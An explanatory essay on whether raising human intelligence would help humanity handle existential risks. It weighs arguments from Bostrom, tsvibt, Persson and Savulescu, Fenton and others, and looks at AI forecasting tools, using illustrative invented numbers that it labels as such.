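# Would greater intelligence alone lead humanity to handle existential risks better?

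## What does it mean to say that more intelligence would make humanity safer?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's long-term potential. The usual examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, and accidents involving technologies that do not exist yet. People who study these risks have often assumed that humanity would handle them better if people were more intelligent, and some have proposed raising human intelligence partly for that reason. Others doubt that it would help, since intelligent people also invented the most dangerous technologies. Who is right depends a good deal on what "more intelligent" means and what else we assume would change with it.

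### What counts as existential

The two-part definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In an interview with the journal Global Policy, he counted a catastrophe as existential if it ends intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically destroys "our future potential for desirable development". A pandemic that killed a billion people would be among the worst events in history, but it would not meet this definition if the survivors rebuilt. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might meet it even if it killed few people.

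Exactly what counts as an existential catastrophe remains unsettled. One question Greaves (2023) raises in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* is whether the relevant loss is of potential or of expected value (the value of possible futures, weighted by their probability). Extinction clearly counts, but the second half of Bostrom's definition is harder to apply because "desirable" calls for a judgement about which futures are worth having, and intelligence alone does not obviously provide that judgement.

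Such risks also build up over time. A hypothetical hazard with a 1 in 1,000 chance of striking each year has a nearly 1 in 10 chance of striking within a century, so handling it well for a decade is not enough.

### Intelligence, rationality and wisdom

Suppose a mother takes her two children up a mountain. Her intelligence lets her read the map, work out their walking speed and see that they will reach the ridge at about the same time as the forecast storm. She needs rationality to believe the forecast on a sunny morning, after weeks of looking forward to the trip, and to turn back if she most wants to get everyone home. She needs wisdom to judge how much danger to her children a view from the top could be worth. She might be very intelligent but not very rational or wise.

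Intelligence is the ability to solve problems where thinking is the limiting factor. Rationality means forming beliefs that fit the evidence and choosing acts that fit one's goals, and wisdom is good judgement about which goals to pursue and which risks to accept. Of the three, researchers mostly measure intelligence, using cognitive tests. *Smart Policy* (Bostrom and Roache, 2009), a paper on enhancement and public policy, describes IQ scores as an imperfect measure of general cognitive capacity. IQ scores also only partly predict rationality.

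Cognitive enhancement is any means of raising human thinking ability, from schooling and drugs to genetic selection. Bostrom and Roache also include the World Wide Web, and they think even academic peer review and the convention against personal attacks in argument belong on the same spectrum, because they improve how people think together. This broad definition is reasonable for their purposes, but it makes it harder to tell whether intelligence *alone* would help. If better institutions count as more intelligence, then "more intelligence makes us safer" is partly a claim about institutions. To test the effect of intelligence, one has to hold institutions constant.

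### What it takes to handle a hazard

To handle an existential risk, someone has to notice it and estimate how likely and how bad it is. Enough people then have to agree on the estimate, want to prevent the harm, coordinate who does what, and do it. To see how different these six steps are, suppose an asteroid several kilometres wide is on course to hit Earth in twenty years.

Noticing an asteroid takes a telescope pointed at the right patch of sky, and a person or program able to pick out a faint dot that has moved between two exposures. Better thinking improves the optics and the software. But a survey with a small budget will cover little of the sky however able its staff are, so money limits detection too. Somebody must also have wanted to look, so the steps do not come in a tidy order. Asteroids are a danger people can already understand, but Slate's *The Case for Radically Enhancing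 Humanity* (2018) raises the possibility that some dangers involve concepts no present human mind can grasp. If such dangers exist, humanity would need greater intelligence to notice them.

Intelligence matters most in estimating the risk. Astronomers have to compute an object's orbit and its margin of error from a few nights of observed positions, turn that into a probability of impact, and work out what an object of that size would do if it hit. A mistake at any step can produce a false alarm or false reassurance. More observations help only if someone can do the calculations.

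The astronomers would probably agree soon, because anyone with a good telescope can repeat the measurements and each new one narrows the range. Most governments and voters cannot check an orbit, so they have to decide whom to trust. Greater intelligence makes the argument easier to follow, but it does not create trust, and an official whose budget would pay for the mission can use that intelligence to find fault with the figures.

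Nearly everyone has a reason to want the asteroid stopped if it will hit in twenty years. If the impact is three centuries away, the calculation is much the same, but everyone who would pay for the mission will be dead before it does any good. Whether they fund it then depends on how much they care about people not yet born, and further work on the orbit will not change that. The *Slate* essay makes a related distinction between catastrophes caused by mistake and those caused by malice. According to the essay, cognitive enhancement would probably be a partial solution to the first and "a mixed bag" for the second, since many people who might want to do mass harm are already intelligent.

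Coordinating raises a collective-action problem, in which each party gains by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. A government that lets others pay for the mission saves money and gets the same protection. *Existential Risks* (2017), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, argues that individual nations will therefore tend to underinvest in reducing the risk of disaster. An impact known to be coming may be the exception, because a rich country might pay for the whole mission to save itself. The problem is worse for dull precautions, such as funding the telescope survey before anybody has found anything.

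The underlying problem is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who acts. A country that deflects an asteroid benefits every other country but cannot charge them for it. Externalities can also be harmful. A company that steered small asteroids towards Earth to mine them would keep the profits while exposing everybody to a slight chance of impact. Greater intelligence can help diplomats design a treaty that makes each party pay, but it can also help each government see that waiting is cheaper. Which effect is stronger in practice is an empirical question that can't be answered from the definition of intelligence.

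Carrying out the measures means building a spacecraft, reaching the asteroid years ahead of time and changing its speed slightly at the right moment. Thinking is again a serious limit, along with factories, launch sites and funding that has to continue through several changes of government.

So a lack of intelligence is almost the only limit on estimating, a large part of what limits noticing and engineering, and a smaller part of what limits agreeing, wanting and coordinating. The asteroid is an easy case because nobody made it or profits from it. Nuclear arsenals exist because governments believe they gain from having them, so much more of the difficulty lies in wanting and coordinating.

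### The strong claim and the weak claim

"More intelligence would make humanity safer" can mean two things. The strong claim is that greater intelligence lowers existential risk even if motives and institutions stay as they are. The weak claim is that it does so if motives and institutions are suited to using it well. The weak claim is much easier to support, but it is less useful to anyone hoping that enhancement could replace political or moral change.

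Much of the evidence cited for the benefits of intelligence bears only on the weak claim. Bostrom and Roache list studies in which higher cognitive capacity goes with better health, fewer accidents and lower mortality. These are correlations, and Bostrom and Roache say that non-cognitive factors also play large roles in success in life. Even if intelligence does cause these outcomes, people who use it to avoid a car crash are protecting themselves, so they already have a motive to take care. With existential risk, most of the benefit of care goes to strangers, many of them unborn, and the person who understands the danger best may earn a living by creating it.

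An example with invented numbers shows the gap. Suppose humanity handles a hazard only if all six steps succeed, and the chance of this is the product of the steps' probabilities. Suppose noticing, estimating and carrying out each have a probability of 0.8, which a large rise in intelligence would raise to 1. Suppose also that a cleverer population invents more, and so faces eleven hazards instead of ten. Intelligence does not change the probabilities of agreeing, wanting and coordinating, which are each 0.5 in a badly organised world and 0.95 in a well organised one.

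| Invented example | Hazards left unhandled before the rise in intelligence | Hazards left unhandled after it |
|---|---|---|
| Badly organised world | 9.4 of 10 | 9.6 of 11 |
| Well organised world | 5.6 of 10 | 1.6 of 11 |

If each unhandled hazard carries an equal chance of ending humanity, the same rise in intelligence cuts the danger by more than two thirds in the well organised world and slightly raises it in the badly organised one. Someone who had studied only the well organised world would have excellent evidence for the weak claim, but would be wrong to apply it to the badly organised one.

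The example shows where the disagreement has to lie, though its numbers prove nothing about the real world. Without the eleventh hazard, the strong claim holds in both rows, although the gain is small in the badly organised world. The gain grows if intelligence also improves agreement and coordination, as defenders of the strong claim expect. They therefore need to show that the extra hazards are few, or that greater intelligence improves the three steps that the example holds fixed. A critic who refutes the strong claim would still need a separate argument against the weak one.

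### How the debate began

Critics later picked out a remark from *Cognitive Enhancement* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2009), a survey of methods and ethics. Responding to the worry that enhancement is a kind of arms race, in which one person's gain is another's loss, Bostrom and Sandberg argued that most cognitive abilities are not like that and that society's pressing problems "would be more readily solved if its members were smarter, wiser, or more creative". An enhanced person who solved such a problem would also benefit others. The remark is about social problems in general and does not mention existential risk. It also includes wisdom, so it falls well short of the strong claim. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short piece for the website Edge, is more guarded about the effects of brain power. It says human brains are responsible for advances that "for better and worse, undergird modern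 civilization".

Roko (2009) made the link to disaster explicit in the same year, in *Intelligence enhancement as existential risk mitigation*, published on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning. Roko argued that the best way to avert a disaster is often hard for ordinary people to follow, so the sound answer gets lost in squabbling. Raising the average voter's intelligence by about one standard deviation (15 points on most IQ scales) might, Roko suggested, give politicians a reason to argue logically. The example was American support for corn ethanol, which would supposedly have collapsed if voters could do a simple calculation of how inefficiently corn stores sunlight. This example fits the strong claim poorly because, by Roko's own account, the policy was also backed by a farming lobby that liked the extra revenue, and the lobby's support did not depend on getting the calculation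 wrong.

One commenter thought most people could understand such arguments but "simply don't give a damn". Another pointed out that more intelligence would also make people more competent at potentially world-destroying research, but guessed, without much confidence, that the protective effect would be somewhat larger. A third wanted to improve rationality before intelligence.

In the discussion under the post, Bostrom's co-author Anders Sandberg wrote "I do not know" when addressing whether enhancement would reduce existential risks. He thought it was likely to help, because intelligence correlates with cooperation and long-term thinking, but allowed that fearfulness or an inborn tendency to discount the future might matter more. A follow-up post on the site cited correlations between average test scores and the quality of government. One reader replied that the causation more plausibly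 ran the other way, since good governments run good schools, which raise test scores.

Torres (2010) challenged this assumption directly in *If Only We Were Smarter!*, an essay in the magazine of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Torres quoted Bostrom and Sandberg's sentence, called the idea behind it "a common supposition", and noted that most writers who share it have problem-solving in mind and leave out wisdom. Torres argued from history, in which human cleverness and destructiveness appear to have grown together. This is at least the right kind of evidence against the strong claim, because it comes from people with the motives and institutions they actually had. But it is only a correlation, and many other things grew over the same period.

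The assumption has persisted despite the challenge. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, tsvibt (2025), who works on amplifying human intelligence, admits to having "always taken it for granted" that more brainpower is good for humanity. tsvibt wrote the essay after several people asked whether a larger supply of very able people would mean more of them working on artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI system able to do most cognitive work at least as well as people) before anyone knows how to make it safe.

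## What are the arguments that smarter people would handle existential risks better?

tsvibt answered the worry about extra AGI researchers in two parts. The second, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, collects reasons to think that raising human intelligence would increase the danger. The first gives the reasons for hope, and the most developed of these is that humanity is short of ideas.

### Safety takes more ideas than harm

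Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Good outcomes are narrow targets. Most changes to a body, a machine or a society make it worse.
2. Doing good in a difficult field therefore takes more understanding than doing harm.
3. Some tasks allow only one attempt, so people have to get them right by thinking, because they cannot learn from failure.
4. Humanity lacks the ideas it needs for several tasks of this kind.
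5. So extra brainpower adds more to humanity's power to do good than to its power to do harm.

tsvibt's example for the first two premises is surgery. Anybody with a knife can cut a patient open, but to help the patient one has to know where and how to cut and what to do afterwards. On the third premise, tsvibt adds that people who don't mind causing harm usually get many attempts. Someone who only wants to build an AGI can fail a hundred times and learn from each failure. Someone who wants to build a safe one may get a single try, because on tsvibt's view an unsafe AGI would kill everyone.

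The first two premises seem right, but the conclusion also depends on what humanity can already do. Suppose that building a dangerous machine takes 60 units of understanding and making it safe takes 90. If humanity has 65 units, it can already build the machine, so more intelligence can only help with safety. If it has 50, a rise to 70 would let it build the machine but not make it safe. The argument is therefore strongest for dangers that already exist and weaker for technologies that are just out of reach. AGI, tsvibt's main concern, could belong to either group. If people are going to build it soon anyway, the benefit of extra intelligence depends on how much of it goes into making AGI safe.

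The third premise also covers fewer cases than it seems. A space agency can practise on asteroids that threaten nobody, and engineers can test a reactor's cooling system without melting the core. Foresight matters most when no test is close enough to the real event, and tsvibt thinks AGI is such a case.

To support the fourth premise, tsvibt points out that nobody knows how to make an AGI safe, or how to persuade nearly everyone to hold off on building one for a century. A commenter on *New cause area*, a forum post proposing that donors fund work on raising human intelligence, suspected that the world lacks people to carry out existing ideas more than it lacks new ideas. The poster replied that it is probably short of both, and that working out how to put ideas into practice itself requires ideas. tsvibt gives a similar answer to people who would rather have more wisdom, arguing that judgement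 is also a difficult mental task, so brainpower should help with it.

This reply has some merit, but if every obstacle counts as an unsolved thinking problem, no evidence could show that something other than thinking was missing. A clever reformer might work out how to buy off the farming lobby that backed corn ethanol, but would still need to find someone willing to pay.

### Knowing when an answer is right

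Greater intelligence might help people tell good ideas from bad ones. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this argument to the alignment problem, which is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people want them to pursue. It argues that researchers today are often confident of solutions that turn out to be wrong. In most fields this does little lasting damage, because researchers can learn from their mistakes, but the first serious mistake with an AI far more capable than any human could be the last. The page also claims that somewhat more intelligent people could tell when they really had a solution. If so, they might solve a problem that present researchers can't.

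The last premise rests on two historical examples. Alchemists believed they were close to turning lead into gold. In principle that belief should feel different from a physicist's knowledge of how to knock particles out of a lead atom, but the alchemists could not tell the difference. Einstein, on the other hand, worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before anyone could compare clocks in orbit with clocks on the ground. People a step or two smarter than Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann might notice when they were rationalising, and the ideas they expected to work might actually work. They would still make plenty of mistakes but would not be systematically overconfident.

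The alchemists are an awkward example because Isaac Newton was one of them. The chemists who later gave up on making gold were not obviously brighter than Newton, but they had better instruments and could read about other people's failed experiments. So the history of chemistry supports the case for better scientific institutions at least as strongly as the case for better brains. A defender can fairly answer that those institutions work by letting people fail repeatedly, which the alignment problem may not allow. But the argument then rests mostly on Einstein, who spent the last decades of his life on a unified theory that never worked. One famous success from thin evidence shows that such leaps are possible, but not that a person can become reliable at them.

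*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* attaches many conditions to the proposal. The augmented people should start out visibly altruistic, their intelligence should rise slowly, and they should work in a well-designed institution with well-designed incentives. They would also need years or decades, and governments would have to shut down the AI companies first. This is the weak claim, and it requires more than suitable motives and institutions among the researchers. Before they started work, people of ordinary intelligence would have to stop an international race, which is one of the hardest coordination problems humanity has ever faced.

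Another commenter under *New cause area* also noted that an enhanced child born today would not be doing research for 20 to 25 years, which could be too late if AGI arrives within 15. The poster replied that nobody should be very sure AGI will arrive that soon, and that having a way out in 40 years instead of 50 might cut existential risk by roughly a percentage point. This figure is a guess, and it assumes that humanity gets through the first 40 years by other means.

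### Whether brainpower would change what people want

tsvibt does not simply take good motives as given. Several of the essay's arguments are meant to show that greater intelligence would improve them, which would bring the case closer to the strong claim.

One argument is that smarter people would create abundance, which would help humanity handle existential risks. If millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and ageing, people would have less reason to gamble on an AGI that might do the same. A richer society would also have more time and money for overseeing dangerous research, and its members would find it easier to care about strangers and the distant future. As evidence, tsvibt cites the centuries-long trend towards longer lives, more liberty and less war, which growing wealth may have caused. But people also developed nuclear weapons during those centuries, so the trend is weak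 evidence about existential risk in particular.

Another argument is that smarter people would feel abstract dangers more vividly. People recoil if told that the needle approaching their arm has just been in an HIV-positive patient, even though the virus is invisible and its transmission is abstract, because they understand the danger. tsvibt thinks sufficiently intelligent AI researchers would come to feel the same way about AGI. tsvibt admits that very able people can deceive themselves, but thinks it is harder to do so about something concrete and near. The comparison is a little generous, since the needle immediately threatens one person, who gains nothing from the injection, while an AI researcher earns a salary from the work and faces a share of the danger that is uncertain and in the future.

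tsvibt also expects social pressure to help. Researchers can dismiss warnings from people they think know less than they do, but would find it harder to dismiss a crowd of obviously abler people who nearly all agreed. More generally, if everyone becomes more capable, the majority gets better at restraining the few who would do something reckless. tsvibt makes this conditional on the enhancement being widely available, which is a condition about institutions. And a majority that restrains 99 reckless projects out of 100 has done very well by the standards of ordinary policing, but with some technologies the hundredth would be enough.

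### The reversal test

The arguments so far are about how intelligence might help. In *The Reversal Test*, Bostrom and Ord (2006) instead ask opponents of enhancement why they think the present level of intelligence is the right one.

They start from status quo bias, an irrational preference for an option because it is how things already are. One study they cite asked two groups of Californian electricity customers to choose among combinations of price and reliability, and most people in each group chose the service they already had. In the group with very reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it, and only 5.7 per cent preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the other group, 58.3 per cent chose to keep what they had, and only 5.8 per cent wanted the more reliable service.

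Bostrom and Ord suggest detecting the same bias in ethics by reversing the proposal. If someone thinks raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall, we can ask whether lowering it would be good. Most people say no, which implies that the present level is a local optimum, where a small change in either direction would make things worse. A scale with many possible values has only a few such points, so it would be a striking coincidence if humanity were at one. Anyone who believes it is should explain why, and if they can't, we should suspect bias. tsvibt turns this into a three-line argument that greater intelligence would reduce existential risk, but admits that it isn't really a proof.

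The best available explanation is that institutions have adapted to the abilities people have, so no coincidence is needed. Bostrom and Ord themselves say that making everybody four inches taller would probably bring no net benefit, because doors, clothes and vehicles suit people's current heights. Something similar may be true of safety. We are partly protected from engineered pandemics because few people are able to engineer one, and regulators have designed their rules around that fact. A sudden rise in ability would weaken this protection before anyone had replaced it.

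Bostrom and Ord reply that such transition costs occur only once, while the benefits of enhancement are permanent. This is convincing for school curricula and tax codes, which are among their examples, but much less convincing for existential risk, because the transition might cause extinction, which would leave no permanent benefits. They also argue that enhancement would reduce some serious threats, such as natural pandemics and dangers nobody has yet understood. That may be true, but it's a separate argument about how intelligence helps, and the reversal test provides no support for it.

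Bostrom and Ord offer a second version, the double reversal test, for people who still think the status quo is best. In it, a chemical in the water supply is about to cause everyone mild brain damage, and a safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to cancel it out. Surely people should take the therapy. Years later the chemical begins to disappear, so everyone will gradually become more intelligent than they were before the contamination. Poisoning the water again to prevent this seems absurd. They argue that if it would be wrong to prevent this rise, there is a strong case for bringing about the same rise in a world where nobody was ever poisoned.

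This is a good reply to people who dislike enhancement merely because it is new. But most people who refuse to poison the water are probably thinking of health, enjoyment and what it is like to lose one's abilities. Very few will have considered how the rise in intelligence affects the chance of extinction, so their reaction is poor evidence about it. The population in the story also recovers gradually, which gives its institutions time to adjust.

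The test is also hard to apply to existential risk because "would less intelligence be worse?" has no obvious answer. A humanity that had never been clever enough to split the atom would face no nuclear war. Somebody who thinks, as Torres did, that cleverness and destructiveness have grown together might say that less intelligence would have been safer, and that person passes the test. Bostrom and Ord allow for this. They say that the philosopher Michael Sandel may pass it on a related question, because he seems to want parents to have less influence over their children's traits than they do now. Someone could also hold that a fall in intelligence *now* would be dangerous because duller people would be guarding the remaining warheads, while a rise would be dangerous because of what people would invent next. This view may be wrong, but it explains why both directions could be bad without relying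 on luck.

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, likewise argues that Bostrom and Ord overlooked a way to meet the burden of proof, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they thought. Bostrom and Ord had already conceded that the test is less conclusive about very large changes, since a wide range of values is more likely to contain an optimum than a narrow one. So it supports a modest general rise in intelligence more than the creation of people smarter than Einstein. For a modest rise, it does show that "things are fine as they are" is not an argument, but it can't show whether the rise would make extinction more or less likely.

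### One per cent of ten million scientists

Modest rises are also the subject of Bostrom (2008), in *Three Ways to Advance Science*, a short piece for the *Nature* podcast. Imagine a cheap and completely safe drug that improves all-round mental performance by 1 per cent. No single user would notice much. But if the world's 10 million scientists all took it, the effect on the rate of progress would be roughly that of adding

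10,000,000 × 0.01 = 100,000

new scientists. Each year the inventor would contribute as much to science, indirectly, as 100,000 average scientists. Bostrom remarks that even Einstein or Darwin at their best could not match that.

The calculation assumes that 1 per cent better thinking produces 1 per cent more science, and that scientists' contributions add up. But scientists often duplicate each other's work, and many spend much of their time waiting for equipment or grants. Suppose, for illustration, that total output grows only with the square root of total brainpower. A drug that raised brainpower by 1 per cent would then still raise output by about 0.5 per cent, a very large gain equal to the work of 50,000 average scientists.

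Simple addition could also understate the benefit if science lacks a few people of very unusual ability. On an idealised bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, raising everyone's score by one point increases the number of people above 160 by about a third. This matters for the alignment argument because a few people of greater ability might solve a problem that is too hard for anyone alive today, while 100,000 more ordinary scientists might not.

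Neither adjustment accounts for where the extra effort goes, which is the estimate's main weakness when applied to existential risk. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10 million scientists work on preventing existential catastrophes (another invented number). The drug would add the equivalent of ten scientists to that work and 99,990 to everything else, including whatever research creates the dangers. A foundation that wanted only the safety benefit could get it by hiring ten people. Bostrom was writing about scientific progress and did not offer the estimate as an argument about extinction. Using it as one would require a separate argument.

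### Getting the extra thinking from machines

In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt propose using the added intelligence from AI to reduce existential risk from the start. They regard rapid AI progress as the greatest source of existential risk today, but argue that some uses of AI could also lower the risk, and that people can speed up those uses without waiting for the market. They reason that people handle new dangers better when they see them coming, that groups often miss agreements that would benefit everyone, and that AI can help people foresee dangers and reach such agreements. They suggest that perhaps 30 per cent of the people working on existential risk should already be focusing on this.

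The proposed tools include AI forecasters, fact-checking systems that different parties could all trust, software that searches for mutually acceptable deals, and automated inspectors that check whether a country is keeping to a treaty without leaking its secrets. Several are meant to help with agreeing and coordinating, the steps where raw intelligence seemed to help least in the asteroid case. If these tools worked, they would be important evidence for the strong claim.

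So far the evidence is nearly all about forecasting, where progress has been very fast. Researchers often measure accuracy with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 80 per cent for something that then happens scores 0.04. In 2024 results collected in *Foresight Arena* (2026), superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments) averaged 0.096 on the ForecastBench benchmark. The general public scored 0.121, and the best language model without access to human forecasts scored 0.136. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) reviews several studies from 2025 in which the models still trailed the experts, including one in which they were systematically overconfident on 300 questions from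 a prediction market.

In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. That may have happened sooner. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute suggested that AI systems had reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, which it runs. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth out of hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies involved, cautions that parity on ForecastBench means only that the scores are statistically indistinguishable, and that tournaments like the Cup are closer to exhibition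 matches than to strict head-to-head tests.

Even if AI systems now forecast as well as the best people, they have shown it only on questions that resolve within months. Nobody can score a forecast about human extinction in time to learn from it. The forecaster at Telling the Future thinks AI's great advantage is that it can ground almost every part of a forecast in historical base rates, or how often similar things have happened before. But the base rate for human extinction is zero, and an accident with a new technology may have no similar cases.

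Governments also need conditional forecasts, such as whether signing a treaty would make war less likely. About a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared in 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. Experts there expect gradual improvement, and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead, because countries that sign treaties may already have been getting along.

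There seems to be much less evidence for the negotiating and inspecting tools, and it's unclear whether AI agents acting for rival owners would cooperate at all. If they work, they could help when two governments would both like to stop an arms race and carry on only because neither can check what the other is doing. A trustworthy inspector would solve that problem, but it wouldn't end a race that one of the governments would rather win. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also worry that small groups could use coordination tools to seize power, that tools for making binding commitments could set off a contest in extortion, and that humanity might commit itself to certain choices before it is wise enough to make them. In their appendices, they discuss the concern that work on useful applications could speed up AI in general.

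Who gets AI forecasting tools first will depend on who pays for them. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, a founder of the forecasting company Preseen says hedge funds are normally the quickest buyers. Another company, Mantic, has done some work for the British government. The Preseen founder expects the technology to do good, but is "a little bit scared" that Russia or China may have better systems. A hedge fund that foresees a disaster can profit by betting on it without preventing it.

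## How could greater intelligence increase the danger?

tsvibt, whose full name is Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, began the hopeful case with the idea that harming is easier than helping. In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu started from much the same idea and concluded that raising human intelligence could help to destroy humanity.

### One malevolent person may be enough

Slightly rearranged, their argument is:

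1. Cognitive enhancement would speed up science.
2. As science advances, smaller and smaller groups, and eventually single people, become able to harm millions, for instance with nuclear or biological weapons.
3. Causing great harm is much easier than doing good on the same scale, so protection is unlikely to keep pace.
4. Very few people want to cause such harm, but in a population as large as ours there are bound to be some.
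5. So cognitive enhancement makes catastrophe more likely, in this respect at least, unless people's motives improve a great deal first.

The improvement they had in mind was moral enhancement by drugs or genetic changes, which they admitted was a long way off.

Bailey, the science correspondent of *Reason* magazine, doubts in his column *Too Smart for Our Own Good* that cleverer populations are more dangerous. Americans gained about 22 IQ points between 1932 and 2002. The average number of international conflicts under way each year fell from six in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s, and England's murder rate is a fortieth of what it was in 1300. These trends suggest that a rise in intelligence needn't make the average person more violent, but Persson and Savulescu never claimed it would. Their argument requires only a few exceptions. At England's modern rate of 0.6 murders per 100,000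 people, there would still be 48,000 murders a year in a world of 8 billion. Hardly any murderers want to end humanity, but a few people have wanted something close to it. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a doomsday cult that sought weapons able to kill nearly everyone.

Critics mostly attacked the third step. Persson and Savulescu had pointed to the 2007 shooting at Virginia Tech, where one man killed 32 people in a couple of minutes, and said it is almost never possible to save 32 lives in that time. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, called this "manifestly absurd". In 2009 a passenger on a flight to Detroit tackled a man trying to set off a bomb, and probably saved all 290 people on board. Harris also argued that eradicating smallpox has saved at least as many lives as the disease would have taken.

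Persson and Savulescu answered in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2013) that the passenger could save those lives only because somebody else had put them in danger. Most drivers could drive into a crowd on any day, but most will never have the chance to save as many people. The smallpox programme took ten years and had to cover every country, whereas a deliberate epidemic would spread much faster, and causing one would take less medical knowledge than making a vaccine. They compare a person's life to a house of cards, which stands only if nearly all the cards stay in place and falls if one is removed.

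Persson and Savulescu seem right about how often ordinary people get the chance to do harm and to prevent it. But for existential risk, it matters more whether a defence against a particular weapon is ready before someone uses it, and vaccines show that this is sometimes possible. Their point about how long the effects last is stronger. Stopping one madman from destroying the world doesn't prevent another from trying, but if one succeeds, the destruction is permanent.

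Nielsen asks whether anyone will discover a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple procedure that a small group with ordinary schooling could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen thinks that under present institutions somebody probably will find one, but doesn't argue for this in detail. The intelligence of whoever used the recipe would hardly matter, because following it takes far less ability than discovering it. Enhancing only kind and careful scientists could therefore still add to the danger, since others could use what they discovered. The danger of a recipe also depends on what people have discovered before it, since a pathogen that would devastate one population may do little to another that is already immune. Nielsen worries most about recipes that would be extremely hard to defend against, no matter what else people had invented.

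### Science also protects

Elizabeth Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), replied that Persson and Savulescu had overstated the risks of faster science and undervalued its benefits. Her main example is climate change. Enhancement might produce scientists who could reverse the effects of carbon, or economists "who can sell alternative energy to brighter politicians". Without enhancement, she argues, the solution may come too late, so refusing to enhance people could also threaten human survival.

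Fenton also objected to Persson and Savulescu's comparison of science to a lottery. They had said it would be "almost crazy" to enter a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of winning a little. They thought science similarly offers people who already live well slightly better lives in return for a slightly higher chance of dying soon. Fenton pointed out that many people don't live well, and that someone with a serious disease or a failed harvest could gain enormously from science.

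This is a good answer to whether enhancement would be worth having, but curing a painful disease does not make extinction less likely. Only the part of her reply about protection bears on existential risk, and climate change is a favourable example for it because no enemy will study a cheaper solar panel and look for a way around it. People defending against engineered diseases would face such an enemy, and whatever made them cleverer could make the attacker cleverer too.

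Fenton also objects that moral enhancement would itself require a lot of new science, so it makes little sense to slow science down while waiting for it. Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2022), call the result a "spinning wheel of delays". They suggest giving cognitive enhancement first to researchers trying to develop moral enhancement, and later to anyone who accepts moral enhancement as a condition. This might work if governments could control access, but tsvibt thinks restricting it would be largely infeasible and ethically fraught.

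Persson and Savulescu say they never wanted to halt cognitive enhancement. They say they claimed only that faster science is worse in one respect, and explicitly left the overall balance open. But readers had some reason to think they meant more, because Bailey quotes a sentence from their 2008 paper that calls the growth of knowledge "instrumentally bad for us on the whole". Persson and Savulescu have since speculated that technological development became harmful overall about half a century ago, when it first gave people the means to destroy the world, and will remain so until people can handle those means responsibly.

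The modest version still holds despite Fenton's reply. Faster science would protect people from some dangers, but it would also give more power to the few who want to misuse it. Neither effect automatically cancels the other, so the overall result depends on how large each is.

### Counting protectors and destroyers

If everybody's test score rose by 10 points on the idealised bell curve described earlier, which has an average of 100, the number of very able people would grow proportionally much more than the average score.

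| Score above | People per million before the rise | People per million after it | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 22,800 | 91,200 | 4 |
| 145 | 1,350 | 9,800 | 7 |
| 160 | 32 | 430 | 13.5 |

If protecting humanity and destroying it take the same ability, a rise in intelligence multiplies the numbers of potential protectors and potential destroyers by the same factor. The danger could still grow, because it may take many protectors to prevent a disaster that one destroyer could cause.

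Suppose, with invented numbers, that anyone with a score above 160 could build a weapon that would end humanity, and that one in a million of these people wants to. In a world of 8 billion people, the 10-point rise increases the number above 160 from about 250,000 to 3.4 million. The chance that at least one of them wants to end humanity rises from 22 per cent to 97 per cent. Suppose also that one in a thousand of them works on defences, so the number of defenders rises from 250 to 3,400. If a good defence takes 100 defenders, humanity already had enough, and the rise mainly adds danger. If it takes 1,000, the rise makes a good defence possible for the first time.

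Even a good defence would have to improve as the number of attempts grew, or the risk would rise. If it stops 99 per cent of attempts, a single attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success. With 13 separate attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 12 per cent. To return this to 1 per cent, the defenders would have to let through fewer than one attempt in 1,300.

The table also offers some support for enhancement. If harm is easier than protection, as Persson and Savulescu say, destroyers need less ability than protectors. Suppose that destroying takes a score of 145 and protecting takes 160. Before the rise, there is one person able to protect for every 43 able to destroy, and afterwards there is one for every 23, so enhancement improves the ratio of protectors to destroyers. This is reassuring if safety depends on the ratio, as it might if each protector could watch a certain number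 of laboratories. It is much less reassuring if one successful attack is enough to cause a catastrophe, because the number of people able to attack still increases sevenfold.

Real scores may not follow the bell curve closely at the extremes, and a high score isn't enough to build a weapon. A would-be destroyer also needs money, equipment and often colleagues who won't report the plan. These obstacles make the invented 97 per cent far too high for the present day. But if a recipe for ruin removed most of them, the number of people both able and willing to use it would matter a great deal.

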